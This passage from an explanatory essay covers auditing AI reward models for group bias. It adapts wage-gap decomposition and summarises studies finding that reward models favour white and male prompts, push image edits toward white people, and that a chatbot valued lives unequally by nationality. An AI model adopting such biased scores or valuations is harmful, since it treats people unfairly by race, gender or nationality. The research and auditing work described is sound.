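The transition part also mixes the program's own decisions with everything else that affects people's careers. Suppose employers dismiss members of B more often, the program gives everyone the same support, and the transition part is 5. Now suppose employers treat the groups alike, but the program offers coaching only to A, and coaching raises anyone's chance of keeping a job from 80 to 90 percent a month. The transition part is again 5, but the program caused all of it. The auditor can tell these cases apart by calculating B's value under the support that A receives. B's value stays at 5 in the first case and rises to 10 in the second.

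Some related decompositions use causal models. *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies* (2025), for example, studies how much a decision system improves each group's qualifications over time. It divides the difference between groups into the system's direct effect, its delayed effect and an effect of the environment alone, by comparing the system with hypothetical ones, including one that never treats anybody. An auditor of the employment program would need something close to this.

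*What Hides behind Unfairness?* (2024) examines whether the environment itself is fair. It defines an environment as having *dynamics fairness* if changing only a person's group would not change the expected next state or reward. If the environment fails this test, achieving equal long-term results generally requires giving the disadvantaged group extra help. In the first version of the employment example, equal coaching would leave B behind.

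### When the value split breaks down

The split is well defined only if the rewards are. The potential of 5 for members of A in work lowers A's average reward to 0.5 a month, because 90 percent of months bring 1 and 10 percent bring −4. The reward part becomes 10 × (0.5 − 1) = −5, and the transition part is still 5. An auditor would now report that the program's rewards penalise A and that this exactly offsets A's longer employment, although the program's behaviour has not changed.

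There is less room for reward shaping when the designers chose the reward themselves and it counts something real. If the reward is one point for each month in work, a value of 10 means ten expected months in work, and shaping would destroy that meaning. An auditor can then decompose a five-month gap between two groups much like a pay gap. With a learned reward, the auditor should repeat the decomposition with several reward functions that fit the data and check whether the split between explained and unexplained parts stays similar.

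The split also requires calculating what B's rewards would add up to under A's transitions, and the data used to learn the reward may not determine that total. Suppose a training course leads to a job for half of B's members. The data may fit a reward of 1 for taking the course, or a reward of 2 only if the course leads to a job, since both average 1. If the course leads to a job for 80 percent of A's members, the first reward function still averages 1 under A's transitions, while the second averages 1.6.

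Skalse and colleagues prove that this kind of ambiguity can be almost unlimited. If the reward depends on the next state and the data determine only the reward's average, then an action whose results differ in the new environment could have any average reward there. A reward function that depends only on the present state and action avoids this problem, but the designers must then justify ignoring the action's results.

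### What an auditor can decompose

The first usable quantity is the reward difference within a prompt. Suppose a reward model scores applicants for two jobs, and recruiters compared applicants from groups A and B for the same job. The model gives 0.4 points for each year of experience and 0.3 points for being in group A. It also adds an arbitrary constant of 2 points for the warehouse job and zero for the office job. Three-quarters of group A apply for the warehouse job, compared with a quarter of group B. In both jobs, applicants from A average five years of experience and those from B average three.

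| Source of the gap in average reward | Points |
|---|---|
| Constants for the two jobs | 1.0 |
| Experience | 0.8 |
| Group membership | 0.3 |
| Total | 2.1 |

The auditor can remove the meaningless 1.0 by giving each job its own intercept in the regression. Of the remaining 1.1 points, experience explains 0.8 and 0.3 is unexplained. The 0.3 means that when two applicants have the same experience, the model predicts recruiters will choose the member of A 57 percent of the time. If all the rewards doubled, the explained share would still be 73 percent. But if recruiters were noisier in one group's comparisons, the auditor would have to correct for that or report that the split may reflect the difference in noise.

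Choice probabilities are often easier to interpret because they have the same scale for every prompt. An auditor can calculate how often the model would prefer each applicant to a fixed set of competitors, then decompose the average difference between groups in percentage points. Allison accepts such comparisons for describing a population, but not for inferring causes. The probabilities measure how often recruiters would choose someone, and recruiters' inattention can lower them as much as dislike.

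The best quantity to decompose is usually the decision or outcome that follows from the rewards: who gets an interview, what salary a tuned chatbot suggests, or how many months of work a support program produces. These quantities have units, and they don't change when somebody adds a constant to the rewards or shapes them without changing behaviour. The auditor can also compare them with the same quantities in the historical records. For a chatbot, this means decomposing its answers after tuning, because the effect of a reward difference also depends on β and on how likely each answer was before tuning.

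## What audits of reward models have found, and where the bias came from

Several teams have audited reward models and language models for bias since 2025. Most of the studies below change one thing, such as the person a prompt mentions or the base model, and measure how the scores change. None of them uses a wage-gap decomposition. Together, they address whether scores differ between groups and what caused the difference, which are the two parts of a claim that bias was inherited.

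### Holding the answer or the picture fixed

An auditor can rule out differences in answer quality by scoring the same answer under two prompts. Demir and colleagues did this with 1,737 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they mentioned a Black or a white person, or a woman or a man. The right answer was the same for both prompts in a pair. The researchers had a small language model write 16 answers to each prompt, and they excluded answers with racial or gendered words that would have to change to fit the other prompt. An open reward model called Skywork then scored each remaining answer under both prompts.

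| | Race (white minus Black) | Gender (male minus female) |
|---|---|---|
| Average difference in reward | 0.243 | 0.236 |
| Average size of the difference, ignoring its sign | 0.508 | 0.437 |
| How often the white or male prompt scored higher | 69.0% | 73.8% |
| Average difference for answers written for the white or male prompt | 0.331 | 0.379 |
| Average difference for answers written for the Black or female prompt | 0.153 | 0.088 |

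The last two rows show a uniform bonus of about 0.24 for white and male prompts. They also show that an answer scores higher under the prompt it was written for, by about 0.09 for race and 0.15 for gender. Only this second, smaller bonus affects a chatbot trained with GRPO.

Demir and colleagues then used these rewards to train a chatbot that had been tuned only on conversations that never referred to people. At first it treated the groups alike but wasn't very helpful. Training with GRPO made it more helpful, but also made its answers differ more by race and gender, along with its yes-or-no decisions on matters such as loans. Training methods that penalised these differences slowed their growth but didn't stop it. The tuning stage therefore added the bias, though the experiment doesn't show whether the reward model had learned its bonuses from raters or from the language model it was built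 on.

Decomposing the rewards in the table would add nothing, because each answer has the same characteristics under both prompts, so the explained part is zero by construction. Decomposition would be more useful for the trained chatbot's answers, where an auditor could ask how much of a gap in quality comes from, say, shorter answers or less specific advice.

Pictures are harder to match than text. Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, audited five reward models that developers use to judge and improve AI-generated pictures. They fitted this regression separately for each prompt:

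score = β₀ + β₁ × race + β₂ × gender + β₃ × race × gender + error

Fitting each prompt separately removes the per-prompt constants. The pictures came in matched sets showing people of different races and genders in the same pose or setting. But pictures in a set could also differ in earrings, facial hair or background, so the coefficients may include the effects of those details.

Occupation prompts produced the largest gender differences, making up on average 27.4 of the 30 prompts with the widest gaps. Reward models tended to give higher scores to whichever gender is the majority in an occupation, according to American labour statistics. Men also scored higher in many mostly female occupations, but women did not score higher in mostly male ones. HPS and ImageReward ranked pictures of white people highest and pictures of Asian people lowest, even when the prompt described a "dishonest" person,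 so associating white people with good traits does not fully explain the ranking.

These differences matter when developers use the scores to improve pictures. Abdel Magid and colleagues adjusted pictures of people of known race to raise their scores for neutral prompts such as "photo of a doctor". With HPS, 89.2 percent of the pictures of non-white people turned into pictures of white people. The figure was 76.1 percent with ImageReward and 36.2 percent with CLIP, a model that measures how well a picture fits a caption. A version of CLIP also classified the people's race, and HPS is an adapted CLIP, so the classifications are not fully independent of the scores. With another reward model, PickScore, the share of pictures that a filter flagged as unsuitable, mostly for nudity or sexualised poses, rose by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men.

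The regression already measures something much like the unexplained part of a pay gap, with the matched scene as the control. Recording the earrings and backgrounds and adding them as controls would show how much of the gap comes from imperfect matching. How typical each picture is of its occupation would be a bad control, even though it would probably explain much of the gender gap. Using it would mean treating a female pilot's low score as justified because few pilots are women.

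### Whose opinions a reward model matches

Reward models can also match some groups' opinions more closely than others'. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) used seven open reward models to score the possible answers to 493 questions from American opinion surveys. It converted each model's rewards into percentages and compared them with the answers of 60 demographic groups, on a scale from 0 (no match) to 1 (perfect match).

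The level of agreement depended mostly on the model. In a second data set, agreement with respondents overall ranged from 0.73 to 0.93. But the models' rankings of which groups they matched best were largely similar, with an average correlation between two models of 0.67 across all the survey groups. The correlation was 0.91 for income groups but only 0.05 for citizenship. The best-matched people were Southerners with less formal education. Prompting a model to answer as a member of a given group made little difference. Most of the data are from 2024, and newer reward models may behave differently.

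The conversion to percentages makes these results sensitive to the scale of the rewards. Suppose 90 percent of group A answer yes to a question and group B is evenly split. A model that scores "yes" 0.2 points above "no" predicts 55 percent yes, so its agreement is 0.65 with A and 0.95 with B. If the gap is 2 points, the prediction is 88 percent and the agreement is 0.98 with A and 0.62 with B. Both models reward the answer that most of A gave more highly. Elle found poor agreement with some religious groups and with people at the political extremes. Part of the reason may be that these groups are more united in their answers.

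Of these studies, this one would gain the most from an ordinary decomposition, because its groups overlap. For example, a model may match Southerners well only because of their schooling or incomes. An auditor could record the probability the model gives to each respondent's own answer, average it by region, and decompose the regional gap using education, income and age as controls. This would show more precisely which people the model matches, but it wouldn't explain how the model came to match them.

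### Following a gap from raters to videos

In *From Preferences to Prejudice*, Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025) measured gender bias at each stage of tuning a video generator to human preferences. Raters choose between pairs of pictures, developers train a reward model on those choices, and the video generator then learns to produce videos that score well. The three reward models below all began as CLIP, and Cai and colleagues used each to tune the same video generator.

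| Reward model | Raters' choices in its training data | Men's lead in reward, in standard deviations | Share of videos showing men after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (CLIP and the untuned generator) | – | −0.07 | 90% |
| HPSv2.0 | Favoured men in 18 of 26 activities | +0.60 | 96% |
| PickScore | Favoured women in 11 of 18 activities | −0.12 | 69% |
| HPSv2.1 | Not public | −0.10 | 61% |

(The last column converts their balance score, which is the men's share minus the women's.)

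Wherever the raters' choices are public, the rewards favor the same group the raters favored. The base model was the same each time, so something in the preference training must have made HPSv2.0 score men higher. But the generator already showed men in 90 percent of its videos before any tuning, so the raters' choices can't have caused most of that imbalance.

PickScore favors women barely more than CLIP does, yet tuning the generator with it cut the share of men by about 20 points. This result is hard to reconcile with Cai and colleagues' argument that a neutral reward model would only reinforce the generator's imbalance. Tuning the generator with CLIP would have been a useful comparison.

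The evidence on race is weaker. Cai and colleagues report that raters strongly favoured pictures of white people, and that the reward models inherited and amplified this bias. Their figures don't support the claim about the reward models, since all three favoured white people less than CLIP did. HPSv2.0 scored white people slightly below an even share, whereas Abdel Magid and colleagues found that HPS ranked them highest. The two teams used different pictures and prompts, which may explain the conflict, but an auditor shouldn't rely on either ranking alone.

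A decomposition would be most useful for explaining the raters' choices. The count of activities is a raw gap that doesn't control for picture quality. If the image generators produced more convincing pictures of men than of women, raters could have chosen more pictures of men without caring about gender. Controlling for visible flaws, such as distorted hands, would help to separate a preference for men from a preference for better pictures.

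### Changing the labels or the base model

HPSv2.0 and PickScore differ in their pictures and prompts as well as their raters. To isolate the effect of the labels, Cai and colleagues built a data set of 2.94 million pairs of pictures, with each pair showing a man in one picture and a woman of the same ethnicity doing the same thing in the other. They trained two reward models starting from CLIP, one with the man marked as preferred in every pair and the other with the woman.

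One reward model scored men 1.53 standard deviations higher than women, and the other scored them 0.74 lower. After tuning with the first model, the video generator showed men in 98 percent of videos. With the second, it still showed men in 65 percent, even though the labels behind that model all favoured women. The labels must have caused the difference between the two results, because nothing else changed. But no real group of raters is so one-sided, so the experiment shows that labels can shift the output without measuring how much they contributed to the bias in any existing reward model.

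Christian and colleagues instead changed the base model and kept the preference data the same. A text reward model starts as a language model that has already gone through *pretraining*, in which it learns from an enormous amount of text. The researchers trained reward models from two such models, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, with identical comparisons and settings. Each reward model then scored every entry in its vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

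The researchers used psychologists' word lists to measure two kinds of value. *Agency* covers individual achievement, with words like "success" and "freedom", while *communion* covers relationships, with words like "love" and "family". Reward models built on Llama ranked agency words higher than those built on Gemma did, and ranked communion words lower. When the researchers trained reward models on about 77,000 comparisons, the gap was widest at the start, narrowed for the first third of training and then stayed about the same. With a different data set, closing most of the gap took roughly 100,000 comparisons.

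More data did not always remove the gap. Reward models built on a third language model, Qwen, still differed from those built on Llama and Gemma after 100,000 comparisons. Another team's Llama and Gemma reward models differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons, perhaps because that team's training method is designed to preserve some of the base model's abilities. Christian and colleagues found the same contrast in the Llama and Gemma language models themselves, both in the chat versions that their reward models started from and in the pretrained versions that preceded any chat tuning.

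This is strong evidence that reward models inherit something from their base models, but weaker evidence about the role of pretraining text, because Llama and Gemma also differ in size, vocabulary and design. The study measured words rather than groups of people, but the result could matter for hiring. In the recommendation letters that Bohren and colleagues tested, men "spearheaded" projects and women "reliably" maintained them. A reward model built on a language model that favours agency might score the women's letters lower even if its raters had no such preference, but this would need to be tested.

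### Why the scores alone can't identify the source

Suppose a firm's reward model gives applicants from group A 0.5 points more than applicants from group B with the same experience who want the same job. The firm retrains it with a different base model, with labels from raters who can't tell which group an applicant belongs to, and with both changes together. The unexplained gaps are:

| | Original labels | Labels from raters who can't see the group |
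|---|---|---|
| Original base model | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Different base model | 0.2 | 0 |

Decomposing the original scores gives an unexplained part of 0.5 points, but can't show how much of it came from the raters, because the scores contain only the total. Retraining shows that 0.2 points came from the raters seeing the group and 0.3 from the base model.

In this example the two effects add up exactly. If they didn't, the amount credited to each would depend on which one the firm changed first, much as the breakdown of a wage gap can depend on the reference group. The base model swapped in is also neutral here. Real ones probably aren't, so swapping them shows only how much two base models differ, not how biased either is. Christian and colleagues varied both the base model and the preference data, but they studied words, and none of these studies varied both to examine a gap between groups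 of people.

### Exchange rates between lives

Some researchers infer a chatbot's values from its choices instead of auditing a reward model. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, repeatedly made language models choose between two outcomes and fitted a utility, or numerical value, to each outcome. For lives saved in a given country they used this curve:

U = a × ln(N) + b

N is the number of lives, and a and b are estimated separately for each country. The number of lives in country 1 that the model treats as equal to one life in country 2 is then:

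N = e^((b₂ − b₁) ÷ a₁)

Adding a constant to every utility, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, doesn't change this exchange rate, so it doesn't matter that rewards have no natural unit. By this measure, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life.

Such figures are sensitive to small changes in the utility difference because the exchange rate depends on it exponentially. If a₁ is 1, a utility difference of 2.3 gives an exchange rate of ten to one. A difference of 1.6 gives five to one, and a difference of 3 gives twenty to one.

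There is also evidence that the choices depend on how researchers ask. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) suspected that the ranking of nationalities arose because the models had no way to rate all lives as equal. They repeated the comparison with and without a neutral midpoint on the answer scale. The results were very different, and the forced choice produced the ranking. This is a serious objection to the ranking, but it doesn't fully explain the ten-to-one ratio, because a model that valued all lives equally and only had to break ties would still save nine people over one.

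Khan and colleagues found similar instability when language models judged cover letters written to express different cultural values. Asking the model for reasons before its rating changed some preferences considerably, as did telling it that it was a career coach rather than a hiring manager.

Results also depend on the task. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) tested five newer models on the same kind of choice, both as a bare question and as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The broad order of values held across tasks, but exchange rates changed by a median factor of 2.47, enough to turn ten to one into about four to one or twenty-five to one. When the models compared countries on matters such as which has "better vibes", their answers to the bare question favoured richer countries more than their average across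 tasks did. Auditors should therefore ask questions in the form that real users will, and report results for more than one task.

Mazeika and colleagues suggest that these values come from pretraining data, because models from different developers have more similar utilities as they get larger. Similar raters or tuning methods could also make models alike, and a decomposition wouldn't test the hypothesis. An auditor could use one to check whether national income explains the differences between countries, but hardly anyone would accept income as a legitimate reason to value some lives more than others.

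### Which source has the best evidence

None of these studies trained a model on historical labels such as past hires or loan approvals, so they offer no direct evidence on whether models inherit bias from such labels. The link between picture scores and women's share of each occupation looks like an inherited inequity, but it could have come from the captions and photographs used in pretraining, the pictures shown to raters, or the raters themselves.

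Preference data is the best-supported source of gender bias in image reward models. When models with the same base were trained on different preferences, their bias shifted in different directions, and reversing the labels reversed the bias. The evidence that the raters' own judgments caused the bias is less complete, because the reversed labels were artificial and the real data sets differed in their images and prompts as well as their raters.

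The strongest evidence on where text reward models get their values is for the base model, and the contrast in the purely pretrained versions points to pretraining. The video generator's heavy preference for showing men also existed before any preference tuning. So a firm can produce biased results even with unbiased raters, and the effect of biased raters can be small compared with the bias already in the model.

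An auditor can often run the same test on the base model and on the raters' choices, which takes less compute than retraining the reward model several times. If a gap is present in the base model, the raters can't be its only source. If it is absent there but present in the raters' choices and the finished reward model, as men's lead was for HPSv2.0, preference data is the likelier source. The auditor would still have to check whether the raters were responding to the people in the pictures or to how well the pictures were drawn.
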